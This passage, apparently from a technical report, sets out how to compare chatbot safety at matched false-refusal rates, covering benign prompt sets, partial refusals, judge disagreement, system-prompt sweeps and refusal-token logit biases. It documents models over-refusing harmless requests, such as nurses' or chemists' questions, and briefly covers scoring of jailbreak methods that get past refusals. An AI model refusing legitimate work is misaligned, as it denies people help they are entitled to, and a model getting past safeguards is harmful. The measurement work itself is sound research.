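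The pattern was much the same on a later version of LLaDA but not on another diffusion model, Dream-7B. There, Self-Reminder raised the refusal rate on ordinary tasks from 1.1% to 2.6% but barely changed it on XSTest, from 28.3% to 27.5%. RPO raised both rates, to 5.6% and 58.0%. So a low rate on either kind of prompt does not guarantee a low rate on the other.

Matching on ordinary requests shows which of two products gives more harmful help when both refuse the same share of their users' legitimate requests. This is probably what a company choosing a chatbot wants to know. Matching on harmless prompts that look dangerous tests how well the models distinguish such prompts from harmful ones. This matters most to people whose legitimate work sounds alarming, such as nurses asking about overdoses or chemists asking about toxic compounds (whom output classifiers are also prone to block).

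Exam questions are a poor substitute for real traffic, which includes some requests from those nurses and chemists. An evaluator who knows roughly what share of requests look dangerous can combine the two kinds of refusal rate. If 1% of requests resembled XSTest and the rest resembled the ordinary tasks, LLaDA would refuse about 0.5% of legitimate requests with RPO and 1.1% with Self-Reminder. RPO would refuse fewer requests overall than Self-Reminder if less than about 9% of requests looked dangerous, and more if the share were higher. These figures rest on one refusal against five, so they illustrate the method but don't establish which defence is better.

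Another drawback of ordinary requests is that matching on them can take far more prompts. Suppose model B from the earlier example refuses 2% of dangerous-looking prompts but only 0.05% of ordinary ones, or one in 2,000. On equal-variance curves, the slope at B's setting is about 4 for the dangerous-looking prompts, as before, and about 110 for the ordinary ones. To keep the matching error within about ±2 points of harmful compliance, the evaluator would need around 3,200 dangerous-looking prompts or 61,000 ordinary ones. Most outside evaluators couldn't collect that many ordinary prompts, though a developer with access to its own traffic could.

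Sets of dangerous-looking prompts have a different weakness. FalseReject contains only prompts that at least one of four particular models had already refused, and the hard subset of OR-Bench is likewise limited to prompts that models had refused. Human annotators then picked FalseReject's test prompts, choosing ones that seemed sensitive but that a model could safely answer. This selection makes the set more demanding, but it also makes the refusal rates weak evidence of how often people meet false refusals in practice.

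A reasonable compromise is to match the models on benign prompts that look dangerous, where false-refusal rates are large enough to measure, and then run each model at its matched setting on ordinary requests. If one model refuses many more of the ordinary requests, its harm figure came with extra false refusals that the match did not count.

### Partial answers

Many real replies to benign prompts fall somewhere between an answer and a refusal, the only two categories used so far. A model may explain the general principle and leave out the details, or answer an innocent reading of the question and decline the rest.

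Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, counted these replies separately. UpSafe°C adds safety-trained components to an existing model, along with a router that decides how much each component contributes to a reply. The team compared it with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning on the same safety examples. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, the replies divided as follows:

| Version | Full answer | Partial refusal | Full refusal | Both kinds of refusal |
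|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.57% | 2.20% | 26.23% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.13% | 0.98% | 39.88% | 40.9% |
| UpSafe°C | 60.19% | 9.70% | 30.11% | 39.8% |

The two safety-trained versions have nearly the same false-refusal rate if partial refusals count (39.8% for UpSafe°C and 40.9% for ordinary fine-tuning), but they are almost ten points apart if only full refusals count (30.1% and 39.9%). Both methods reduced the share of full answers by between 11 and 13 points. With ordinary fine-tuning, all of that loss became full refusals, while with UpSafe°C about two thirds became partial refusals.

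UpSafe°C has a setting that makes the model stricter or laxer after training, so an evaluator could match it under either definition. The setting would barely need to change if partial answers counted as refusals. If only full refusals counted, the evaluator would make the model stricter until it fully refused another ten in every hundred benign prompts, and harmful compliance would presumably fall too. The narrower definition therefore favours whichever model gives more partial answers, because that model can be made stricter before the harm test.

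Whether that is fair depends on how useful the partial answers are. The typical partial refusal on OR-Bench was 2,227 characters long, compared with 2,787 for a full answer and 48 for a full refusal. This suggests that users often got something of substance, but Sun and colleagues rightly caution that length does not establish usefulness, since a long reply can still avoid the question.

FalseReject comes with two measures that make the same distinction. The compliance rate counts only full answers as successes. On benign prompts, the useful safety rate also counts "safe partial compliance", meaning a reply that helps with the safe reading of a request and withholds anything dangerous. Mistral-7B had a compliance rate of 82.14% and Llama 3.2 1B had 78.43%, so they did not fully answer 17.9% and 21.6% of the prompts, a gap of less than four points. Their useful safety rates were 99.49% and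 86.60%, so they directly refused 0.5% and 13.4%. An evaluator matching the two models would therefore make a small adjustment under the first measure, but a very large adjustment to one of them under the second.

This habit varies by developer. The gap between the two measures was around 30 to 40 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 models and under 15 for OpenAI models such as GPT-4o, which mostly either answered or refused. The result of comparing those families therefore depends especially on how refusal is defined.

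On harmful prompts, the useful safety rate counts both direct refusals and safe partial answers as successes. A model that gave a safe partial answer to every request would therefore score 100% on both harmful and benign prompts without fully answering any legitimate question. When models are matched on this rate, the share of partial answers needs to appear beside it.

Other papers draw the line in other places:

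- *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts direct and indirect refusals together.
- *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) searches replies for words typical of rejection, which can miss a polite evasion.
- *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades how much of the request a reply fulfils: none of it, a substitute, part of it or all of it.
- Jordan counts a different task as a refusal but a different framing of the same task as an answer, and gives clarifying questions a label of their own.

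These are all defensible choices, but the resulting false-refusal rates are not interchangeable.

Careful instructions do not entirely remove the ambiguity. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people labelled the same replies as refusals or not, and each pair agreed on 90% to 95% of them. The disputed replies included requests for clarification and admissions of inability followed by partial help. If a control mostly produces replies of that kind, human labellers will not agree on exactly where the match is.

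### Judging the harmful replies

Partial answers to harmful requests raise a similar problem. The rule need not be the same, because on a benign request it matters whether the user got what they needed, and on a harmful one whether the reply contains anything that would help with the harm. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) sensibly counts a reply that declines and then offers general principles as compliance only if the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. Sun and colleagues were more lenient. They had GPT-4o rate replies for harm from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as unsafe, so a reply rated 4 improved a model's safety score.

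The evaluator also needs to use the same judge for every model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to three small open models, both directly and with eight methods for getting past refusals. They scored the replies in several ways, including keyword matching, which counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. A language model judge rated whether each reply refused and how specific and convincing it was. For one method, keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%) and the model judge counted 4 (2.7%). That method ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the model judge.

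Most of that gap seems to come from replies that neither refused nor helped. The team read 50 of one model's final replies and found that 31 only restated the request. A smaller part may come from how the scoring worked. Both procedures used the same set of several replies to each request, but keyword matching needed only one reply without a refusal phrase, while the model judge's highest score had to pass a threshold.

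The judges also disagreed about plain requests, which make no attempt to get past a model's refusals and are closer to what a matched comparison would normally use. On these requests, the model Vicuna-7B had a harmful compliance rate of 30% by keyword matching, 24% by the model judge and 4% by a specially trained classifier. If one developer had published the 30% figure and another the 4% figure, a reader might have mistaken a difference between judges for a difference between models.

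The measured rate of harmful replies depends on the judge's instructions as well as on which language model is the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 wordings of the instructions and found that changing the wording could move the rate by up to 24.2 points with the same judge. Judges can also differ in what they rate as unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku rated most replies in one category as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. Other judges did not apply that standard, though all the judges' ratings were closer on violence.

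However, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports close agreement between two judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether replies gave "operationally useful harmful content", and GPT-4o rescored 250 of them. The two models agreed on 95.2% of those replies and found nearly the same share unsafe. The narrow question probably helped, since the answer depends less on a judge's own standard for what a model should discuss.

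Refusals seem easier for judges to recognise than harm. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, a simple phrase-matching classifier and a panel of judges agreed on whether the model had refused in 97.3% of 150 replies. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the two judges put Llama 3.1 8B's false-refusal rate at 8.61% and 8.71%, but its harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and 1.12%. The judge is therefore usually a bigger concern in the harm test than in the match.

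Even so, using the same judge for every model does not treat them equally if some write more ambiguous replies than others. Jordan had two judges score nine models on 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion of real organisations. When the models were asked directly, the judges disagreed on 25% of the replies from Gemini 3 Flash and on no more than 3.3% of those from any other model. Under Jordan's main rule, a reply counted as an answer only if both judges said so, and Gemini answered 14.2% of the time. If one judge had been enough, the figure would have been about 39%. The choice of rule would hardly have affected the other eight models.

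The judge sometimes fails to score a reply. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge's safety training made it decline to score 34 of 800 replies, and a native Somali speaker labelled those by hand. Hazimeh and colleagues left out replies that their judge could not classify, which is simpler but can bias a comparison if one model produces more of them than another.

### What to fix before moving a control

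Before the sweep begins, the evaluator should write down:

- the benign set, with its version, the number of prompts on each topic, and any models that its makers used to select the prompts
- the label for each kind of reply to a benign prompt, including partial answers, substitutes and evasions
- how concrete a reply to a harmful prompt must be to count as harmful help
- the judge's exact version and instructions, and what happens when two judges disagree or one declines to score

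UpSafe°C shows that the definition of refusal can determine which model has to become stricter. The evaluator should therefore choose both the definition and the matched setting before looking at any harm results.

If the harm judge turns out to be unreliable, the evaluator can rescore the saved replies with a better one. But changing the benign set or the definition of refusal usually changes the matched setting, so the models have to answer the harmful prompts again at the new setting unless the sweep already covered it. When two definitions of refusal both seem reasonable, it is best to plan for two matches from the start and collect replies to the harmful prompts at both settings.

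## Changing the system prompt

A company writes the system prompt, or standing instructions, for its own chatbot, and users usually can't change it. Developers who connect their programs to the same model write their own system prompts, which may be one sentence about being careful or several pages of rules for a bank's customer service assistant.

For a closed model, the system prompt is often the only refusal control an outsider has. An evaluator can change an open-weight model's next-word probabilities or internal activations, but a closed model runs on its provider's computers, and outsiders can change only a few settings. Sometimes even common settings are unavailable. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) could not set the temperature when they tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini for *SORRY-Bench*. An outsider can also put a filter around a closed model, but unlike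 a system prompt, it cannot remove refusals.

To adjust how often a model refuses, the evaluator writes a series of system prompts that range from lax to strict. The laxest might read "Answer directly whenever you can," a middle one "Decline requests for dangerous instructions," and the strictest "Refuse whenever you are in doubt." The evaluator has to order the prompts by the false-refusal rates measured in the sweep, because a prompt that looks stricter doesn't always make a model refuse more.

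In 2023, Meta removed the safety-focused system prompt it had released with Llama 2, after Röttger and colleagues and others criticised how many harmless requests the model refused. On XSTest, full refusal of safe prompts fell from 38% to 14%. The model still fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe prompts, but the number it only partly refused rose from one to five. Llama 2 probably refused those prompts too easily for the test to show how much the change increased harmful help. A matched comparison needs harmful prompts hard enough that the models give at least some harmful help at the matched false-refusal rate.

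### What 72 system prompts changed in 13 models

The most direct evidence on what system prompts change comes from a November 2026 study by Gupta and Tanwisuth. They wrote eight families of prompts, each built around one priority. Answer prompts favour direct help, and Refuse prompts favour declining unsafe requests. The model is instructed to resolve ambiguity first in Clarify prompts, to avoid guessing in Evidence prompts, and to offer a safe substitute when full help would be dangerous in Safe Help prompts. The other three families, Transform, Source Isolation and Hierarchy, deal with supplied text and conflicting instructions.

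Each family has three levels of clarity. A vague Refuse prompt only names the priority ("Avoid helping with unsafe requests"). An explicit one specifies what to refuse, such as operational details for causing harm. An explicit prompt with a fallback also specifies what to do in doubtful cases. Each level has three wordings, for 72 prompts in total, and the models also ran without a system prompt.

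Ten open-weight models each answered 850 requests under every system prompt: the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts of XSTest, plus 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse. A full run takes about 62,000 replies per model. To save money, the three closed models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each answered only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts under every system prompt.

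Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d' and the criterion for each combination of model, family and clarity level, then used partial η² to estimate how much each factor mattered. Partial η² ranges from 0 to 1 and is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Partial η² for discriminability | Partial η² for the criterion |
|---|---|---|
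| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

The prompt family affects how readily a model refuses much more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, which is lower when a model refuses more readily, averaged 0.302 under Refuse prompts, the lowest of any family, and 0.553 under Answer prompts, the highest. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts.

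Clearer prompts also led to more refusals. Averaged over the families, the criterion fell from 0.506 with vague prompts to 0.435 with explicit prompts and 0.363 with explicit prompts that included a fallback. Discriminability hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). An evaluator could therefore shift the criterion in smaller steps by varying prompt clarity within a family as well as switching between families.

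Average d' varied slightly between prompt families, from 2.25 for Evidence prompts to 2.46 for Answer prompts, but far more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08. The equal-variance formula may explain some of the difference between families, because it can overstate d' when a model refuses less, and models refused least readily under Answer prompts.

These prompts are mostly suitable for matching because, on average, they moved each model approximately along its existing ROC curve.

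### The size of the shift in refusal rates

The table converts the average criteria into rates, using the equal-variance formulas and a d' of 2.37. The rates are illustrative, and no single model produced them.

| Prompts | Criterion | Benign requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse family | 0.302 | 6.8% | 19% |
| All families, explicit with fallback | 0.363 | 6.1% | 21% |
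| All families, explicit | 0.435 | 5.3% | 23% |
| All families, vague | 0.506 | 4.5% | 25% |
| Answer family | 0.553 | 4.1% | 26% |

False refusal falls only from about 6.8% to 4.1% between the strictest family and the most lenient, while non-refusal of harmful requests rises from about 19% to 26%. The non-refusal rate is higher than the rate of harmful compliance would be, because it includes clarifying questions and safe substitutes.

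This range would often be too narrow for matching. Lowering the invented model A's false-refusal rate from 10% to 2% requires raising its criterion by 0.77, about three times the average difference between the Refuse and Answer families.

However, Gupta and Tanwisuth did not write their prompts to cover the widest possible range. Some of the Answer prompts still tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, and one of the Refuse prompts tells it not to over-refuse harmless analysis. A series of prompts written to match false-refusal rates could push the model further in both directions.

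The results for the closed models are the least certain. All 13 models answered the same 28 XSTest prompts, of which 20 were safe, so refusing one more safe prompt under one system prompt raises the false-refusal rate by five percentage points. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis on only those 28 prompts, prompt family still had a larger effect on the criterion (0.215) than on discriminability (0.060). With only the ten open-weight models and all 850 requests, the figures were 0.360 and 0.063. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the closed models, but their places in a ranking by d' could easily change with more data. The study also leaves out replies that a provider blocked, although a user would experience a block as a refusal.

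Gupta and Tanwisuth drew each model's ROC curve from its average d', and they note that they didn't sweep a threshold to produce the curves. Their study is good evidence that system prompts mostly move the criterion, but an evaluator who used those curves to estimate a model's harm at a matched false-refusal rate would have to trust the equal-variance formula.

The labels are another source of error. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled the replies without seeing the requests, and a panel of judges settled disputed cases. One person then labelled 105 replies from the closed models and agreed with the automated label on 72 (68.6%). Most of the disagreements were about safe substitutes. The person found 27, and only five of those had the same automated label.

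To calculate d' and the criterion, replies only need to be labeled as refusals or non-refusals. The published breakdown implies that the person's labels and the automated labels agreed on this for roughly 87% to 90% of the replies. But six of the 27 replies that the person labeled as safe substitutes were automatically labeled as refusals. If a prompt turned many flat refusals into safe substitutes, labels like these would miss part of the change.

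### Prompts that move a model further

A single system prompt can have a much larger effect. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) wrote a long one for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B about responding to people in distress or danger. It instructs the model to decline gently, suggest a first step and point to professional help. On XSTest, the model refused 59.0% of unsafe prompts without a system prompt and 78.5% with this one, while its false-refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 24.0%.

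Those rates give a d' of 1.35 without the prompt and 1.50 with it, a difference within sampling error, while the criterion falls by about 0.49. With the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model refused 63.0% of unsafe prompts and 12.4% of safe ones, which gives a d' of 1.49, almost the same as with the long prompt. The long prompt therefore made the model refuse more often without making it noticeably better or worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. It still did much better than random refusal, which would have raised refusal of unsafe prompts to only about 64% at the same false-refusal rate. The long prompt also lowered the model's score on a test of commonsense reasoning by about five points.

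The Mistral model in the XSTest study is a counterexample. Its safety-focused system prompt raised the rate of full and partial refusals combined from 36.0% to 96.5% on unsafe prompts and from 1.6% to 18.8% on safe ones. The criterion fell by about 1.7, but d' also rose, from 1.79 to 2.70. Unequal variance is unlikely to explain the rise in d'. A single straight line through both points would need a slope of about 1.7, meaning that benign requests vary more than harmful ones, but Cacioli's slopes for language models (on a different task) were all below 1.

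A likelier explanation is that Mistral deliberately released the model without moderation, so it answered many requests that it could have classified as harmful. The prompt may have led it to use a distinction it could already make. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, found something similar inside eight small open models. The models' activations already separated harmful questions from harmless ones without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the separation. The safety prompts mostly shifted the activations for both kinds of question in a direction associated with more refusals.

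For a model like Mistral's, the points with and without a safety prompt probably lie on different curves, so an evaluator who uses them as the two ends of a sweep should not interpolate between them by formula. Measuring several intermediate prompts, all with instructions to refuse some requests, is safer.

In SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues gave five open models a system prompt that stressed safety, and the share of unsafe instructions the models fulfilled fell by 8 to 16 percentage points. For Llama 3 70B, it fell from 35% to 19%. This part of the study had no benign requests, so the drop could come from the models getting better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones or from refusing more requests of every kind.

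A prompt that mentioned only helpfulness also made all five models fulfil fewer unsafe instructions. The effect was tiny for Llama 3 70B, but for Llama 3 8B the share fulfilled fell from 22% to 11%. Adding such a prompt to make a model less strict may therefore have the opposite effect.

### Uneven steps and small changes of wording

Refusal rates can change very unevenly from one prompt to the next in a series. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether a single-purpose assistant refuses questions outside its job, adding to the system prompt one paragraph at a time. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18.4% of off-topic questions with only the first paragraph, 74.6% with six paragraphs and 70.7% with all eight. Off-topic questions are not harmful ones, but an evaluator who gradually lengthens a safety prompt could also see a large jump followed by a reversal. To reach a refusal rate that the jump skipped, the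 evaluator would have to mix two prompts.

Röttger and colleagues found that even minimal edits to a system prompt or a test prompt could flip a reply between refusal and compliance. However, the effects of small edits may largely cancel out over a whole set of prompts. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals in 16 open models while varying the task, the wording and a persona (such as "a Muslim person") whose view the model had to give. Wording mattered least overall, and the choice of model mattered most.

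The wording did have a large effect on some models when it changed whether they could reply freely. When rating how offensive a text is, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52.0% of requests that allowed a free reply, and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.7%. Their averages over all three reply formats were only 17.3% and 13.2%, which implies that they almost never refused when asked for only a label. The format instructions were in the user's message, but a system prompt that asks for short answers could plausibly have the same effect, so instructions about length and format should stay the same throughout a series.

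It also helps to write several wordings for each level of strictness, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, and to average over them. Otherwise an evaluator may find two prompts with the same false-refusal rate but different rates of harm, and be tempted to report the safer one.

A more serious problem is that a prompt can change which requests a model refuses as well as how many. If a prompt only shifted the model's criterion, the order of requests from least to most harmful-looking would stay the same, and only the threshold for refusal would move. But Llama 2 refused to engage with any question that mentioned Hitler when it had its original system prompt, and readily explained why he invaded Poland when the prompt was removed. Mistral's prompt made its model refuse to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people, but the model still complied with nearly identical requests about disabled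 or trans people.

Compared with the plain "helpful assistant" prompt, the long prompt by Barmina and colleagues nearly doubled false refusal on XSTest, but the model complied with about the same share of SORRY-Bench's unsafe instructions (13.6% against 13.2%). When the requests were reworded or translated, compliance fell from 25.4% to 19.0%. The long prompt deals with self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence, whereas SORRY-Bench covers 44 categories, including fraud and legal advice. The prompt's effect on harm probably depends on how many of the test requests concern the topics it names. A series of prompts used for matching should therefore have general wording, because otherwise an evaluator could make a model look safer by naming the topics that appear in the harmful set.

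### The same prompt on different models

Giving every model the same system prompt does not give them the same false-refusal rate. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 2's official safety prompt and a shortened version of it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with 20 replies to each question. Four of their eight models show how differently the same text can work (all figures are percentages of questions):

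| Model | Harmless refused: no prompt | Full prompt | Short prompt | Harmful complied with: no prompt | Full prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code Llama | 6 | 20 | 21 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Orca 2 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 54 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 65 | 20 | 55 |

The short prompt nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Orca 2 but reduced it only from 65% to 55% in Mistral's model. In Llama 2, which already complied with none of the harmful questions, both prompts only added false refusals. Which prompt is stricter can also differ between models. The full prompt caused about twice as many false refusals as the short one in Llama 2 but five fewer per 100 questions in Orca 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

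Audio language models, which take spoken input, also respond unequally to system prompts. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested prompts that stressed helpfulness, scrutiny or safety. The safety prompt generally increased refusals and the helpfulness prompt tended to reduce them, but the effect of the scrutiny prompt varied from model to model. One model, MiMo-Audio, changed little under any of them. If a comparison includes a model that system prompts barely affect, the evaluator has to bring the others to its false-refusal rate.

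It is probably fairest to use the same pool of system prompts for every model and choose for each model the prompt that brings it to the matched false-refusal rate. The models will then often run under different prompts, but the evaluator won't have put more effort into finding a good prompt for one than for another. This can take far fewer replies than running 72 prompts on every request. A pool of 12 prompts and 1,000 benign requests takes 12,000 replies per model, and the harmful requests are needed only for the few prompts that bring the model closest to the matched rate.

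System prompts can also help control refusal more finely. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that changing the system prompt alone can substantially raise or lower refusal. It also compares a model's word probabilities with and without an extreme safety prompt, then uses the difference to adjust the probabilities directly. This adjustment requires access to the probabilities, which an outsider may not have.

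### Refusals that become clarifying questions

A system prompt can get a model to ask what the user wants instead of refusing. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, clarifying questions made up 47.4% of replies under Clarify prompts and 32.3% under the other prompt families. These figures include replies to 2,520 requests that tested conflicting instructions, so they don't show how often models ask questions about harmful or dangerous-looking requests alone.

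Even 32.3% is surprisingly high, because *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely ask for clarification without being told to. The Claude models asked most often, but for at most around 5% of ambiguous questions. One reason for the gap is that prompts in most of the eight families tell the model to ask when something is unclear. The automated labels may also have inflated the figure, because they sometimes counted a full answer as a clarification.

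Clarifying questions can distort a match even when the labels are right. Suppose a model refuses 10% of benign requests and 90% of harmful ones, and gives harmful help with the other 10%. A new system prompt turns half of its refusals into clarifying questions and changes nothing else. If questions don't count as refusals, its false-refusal rate falls to 5% while its harmful compliance stays at 10%. The model appears to have halved its false refusals without giving more harmful help, but it doesn't answer any more requests than before. Its d' falls from 2.56 to 1.52, because a question in reply to a harmful request counts as a failure to refuse. This may partly explain why d' was lower under Clarify prompts (2.28) than under Answer prompts.

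Counting every clarifying question as a refusal would be wrong too. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that a model may ask for more information when a request is unclear, after weighing the harm of a wrong guess against the inconvenience of asking. A nurse who asks about overdoses and has to explain why before getting an answer loses a little time but still gets the answer.

When a model answers a request with a question, the best solution is to continue the conversation. The evaluator can send a prepared reply that gives a harmless purpose for each benign request and repeats the harmful aim of each harmful one, then score the model's next response. If the test allows only one response from the model, the evaluator can match the models' false-refusal rates twice, once counting questions as refusals and once not.

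The evaluator can also avoid prompting for such questions. All three of Gupta and Tanwisuth's Refuse prompts with a fallback tell the model to ask when it is unsure, so even a series of prompts meant to make a model stricter can produce more questions. A fallback that tells the model either to answer or to refuse is better for matching.

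## Changing the probability of refusal tokens

System prompts affect refusals indirectly, and an evaluator can't tell how much a given prompt will change a model's refusal rate without testing it. Changing the probabilities from which the model picks its words controls refusals more directly.

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. A logit bias is a number that the evaluator adds to one token's logit before that conversion.

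Suppose a model begins every reply with one of two tokens, "refuse" or "respond", whose logits are r and s. If p is the probability of refusal, the odds of refusal are:

p / (1 − p) = e^r / e^s = e^(r − s)

Adding a bias of b to the refusal logit changes the odds to:

e^(r + b − s) = e^b × e^(r − s)

The bias therefore multiplies the odds of refusal by e^b. If the model refuses with probability 0.20, the odds are 0.25. A bias of 1.39 multiplies them by 4, which raises the odds to 1 and the probability to 0.50. The same bias raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.08 and one of 0.90 to about 0.97. The formula also holds for a full vocabulary, because the bias does not change the other logits.

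Under deterministic decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. It refuses when r + b is greater than s, or equivalently when the log-odds r − s are greater than −b, so adding a bias is equivalent to setting a threshold on the log-odds. In the two-token case, refusing whenever p is above a threshold T is the same as adding a bias of ln((1 − T)/T). A threshold of 0.1, for example, corresponds to a bias of 2.20. Changing the bias doesn't change how prompts rank by likelihood of refusal, so the model stays on a single ROC curve as long as the first token determines whether the reply is a refusal.

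### Estimating a sweep from one pass

Because the bias acts as a threshold on a score, the evaluator needs to run each prompt only once and record its log-odds of refusal. To get a false-refusal rate of 2% on 1,000 benign prompts, the evaluator sets the threshold between the 20th and 21st highest log-odds. Unlike a sweep of system prompts, this doesn't require the model to write any replies.

This is only an estimate, because a reply that starts with the refusal token may still answer the prompt. A more reliable method is to generate and label two replies to each prompt, one starting with the refusal token and one starting with the most likely other token. If the bias applies only to the first token and decoding is deterministic, these are the only possible replies, so the evaluator can calculate the exact rates of false refusal and harmful compliance at any bias.

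Sampling complicates the sweep because the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. The evaluator can still average the biased probabilities to get the expected share of replies that start with the refusal token. But a request just above the threshold gets a refusal only slightly more than half the time. This is like switching at random between strict and lax thresholds, and it usually puts the model's operating point below the curve for deterministic decoding. Temperature also changes the effect of the bias. If the software adds the bias and then divides the logits by a temperature of 2, a bias of 1.39 doubles the odds of the refusal token instead of quadrupling them.

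The later tokens are random too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* compared deterministic replies with sampled ones in seven open models. At a temperature of 2.0, which is higher than most products use, an average of 91.9% of the deterministic refusals remained coherent refusals when sampled. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused under deterministic decoding got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. A sweep based on deterministic replies would therefore overstate how often such a model refuses when its replies are sampled. If the product samples its replies, the evaluator should run the chosen setting several times per prompt with the product's sampling settings.

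### Refusal tokens added in training

Few released models start their replies with a dedicated refusal token, so someone has to train the model to produce one. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) put a "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every answer, so the model learned to produce one of the two before the rest of its reply. At test time, the software emits the "refuse" token whenever its probability is above a threshold the user chooses.

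They trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline. Some versions were also trained on about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble those requests but should be answered. The test set had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 to answer. Varying the threshold produced a curve of correct refusals against false ones, with no retraining. With contrast data, the model with the token achieved a better trade-off than one trained without it.

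The table gives the refusal rates on requests that should be answered and on unsafe requests, one of the five categories that should be refused. The first four versions ran without a threshold.

| Training data and setting | Answerable requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, no token | 31.8% | 99.2% |
| Refusals, with token | 32.9% | 99.5% |
| Refusals and contrast, no token | 18.2% | 99.2% |
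| Refusals and contrast, with token | 13.3% | 99.5% |
| Refusals and contrast, with token, threshold 0.1 | 22.8% | 100% |

The contrast examples reduced false refusals far more than the token did. The token helped only when the training data included contrast examples, perhaps because without them the model had few examples near the boundary from which to learn when to respond.

A threshold of 0.1 also passes the random-refusal test. It raised refusal of incomplete requests, another of the five categories, from 90.7% to 95.0%. Adding refusals at random until false refusal reached the same 22.8% would have raised refusal of incomplete requests only to about 91.7%.

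However, the results provide little evidence about harm. The other four categories mostly contain requests that a model can't properly answer, such as questions with a false premise. The unsafe requests were too easy to be useful for ranking models by harmful compliance, because every version trained on refusals declined about 99% of them.

Jain and colleagues suggest sweeping the threshold to find the value that gives a specified rate of false refusals, which is most of what a matched comparison requires. They also ran a version of the sweep that took only one pass per request and used the first token as the label, but they used it to maximise F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of refusable requests that the model refused. They chose the threshold on the test requests themselves, so the gain in F1, from 0.935 to 0.946, is probably slightly too high.

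The token did not always match the reply. A judge labelled 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the "refuse" token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with "respond" (14%) as refusals. Many of the 29 said that the model had no personal opinions and then gave useful information anyway. The 46 are the bigger problem for matching, because some false refusals remain even when the evaluator suppresses the refusal token completely. In a separate experiment on questions about dated events, the false-refusal rate never fell below about 35%, so changing the threshold could not bring a model like that to a target of 2%.

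The probabilities were also poorly calibrated. The predicted refusal rate differed from the measured rate by 0.27 on average, and rescaling reduced this only to 0.23. Matching can still work despite these errors, because the evaluator picks the threshold by its measured false-refusal rate and needs the probabilities only to rank the requests sensibly.

Another version had five refusal tokens, one for each category. Suppressing one token mostly left refusals in the other categories unchanged, but requests treating the model as a person were hard to separate from the rest. Separate tokens could help when comparing harm, because the evaluator could reduce safety refusals without also making the model guess at questions it can't answer.

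An evaluator could train such a token into any open-weight model, but the training changes the model's refusals, as the table shows. The evaluator would then be comparing two retrained models. If a released model lacks the token, the evaluator can instead bias the probabilities of ordinary words.

### Why ordinary words are a weak handle

Many refusals start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", but so do many answers. Suppose a model starts its reply to a benign request with "I" 20% of the time, and one in ten of those replies is a refusal. A bias of 1.39 on "I" raises the probability of "I" to 50%, but the chance of refusal rises only from 2% to 5%. Of the 30 points added to "I", 27 go to answers such as "I'd start with the brakes". No bias on "I", however large, can raise the chance of refusal above 10%, because the model refuses in only 10% of replies that start with "I".

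How well "I" as a first word separates refusals from other replies depends on the prompts. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, asked Llama 3.1 8B open-ended questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. "I" opened 99.5% of the refusals and only 1.7% of the other replies. Because the model answered far more often than it refused, non-refusals still made up about 13% of all replies starting with "I". These were exam-style questions, whose answers naturally begin with words like "The" or "To". Requests for advice or a personal letter would probably draw many more answers that start with "I".

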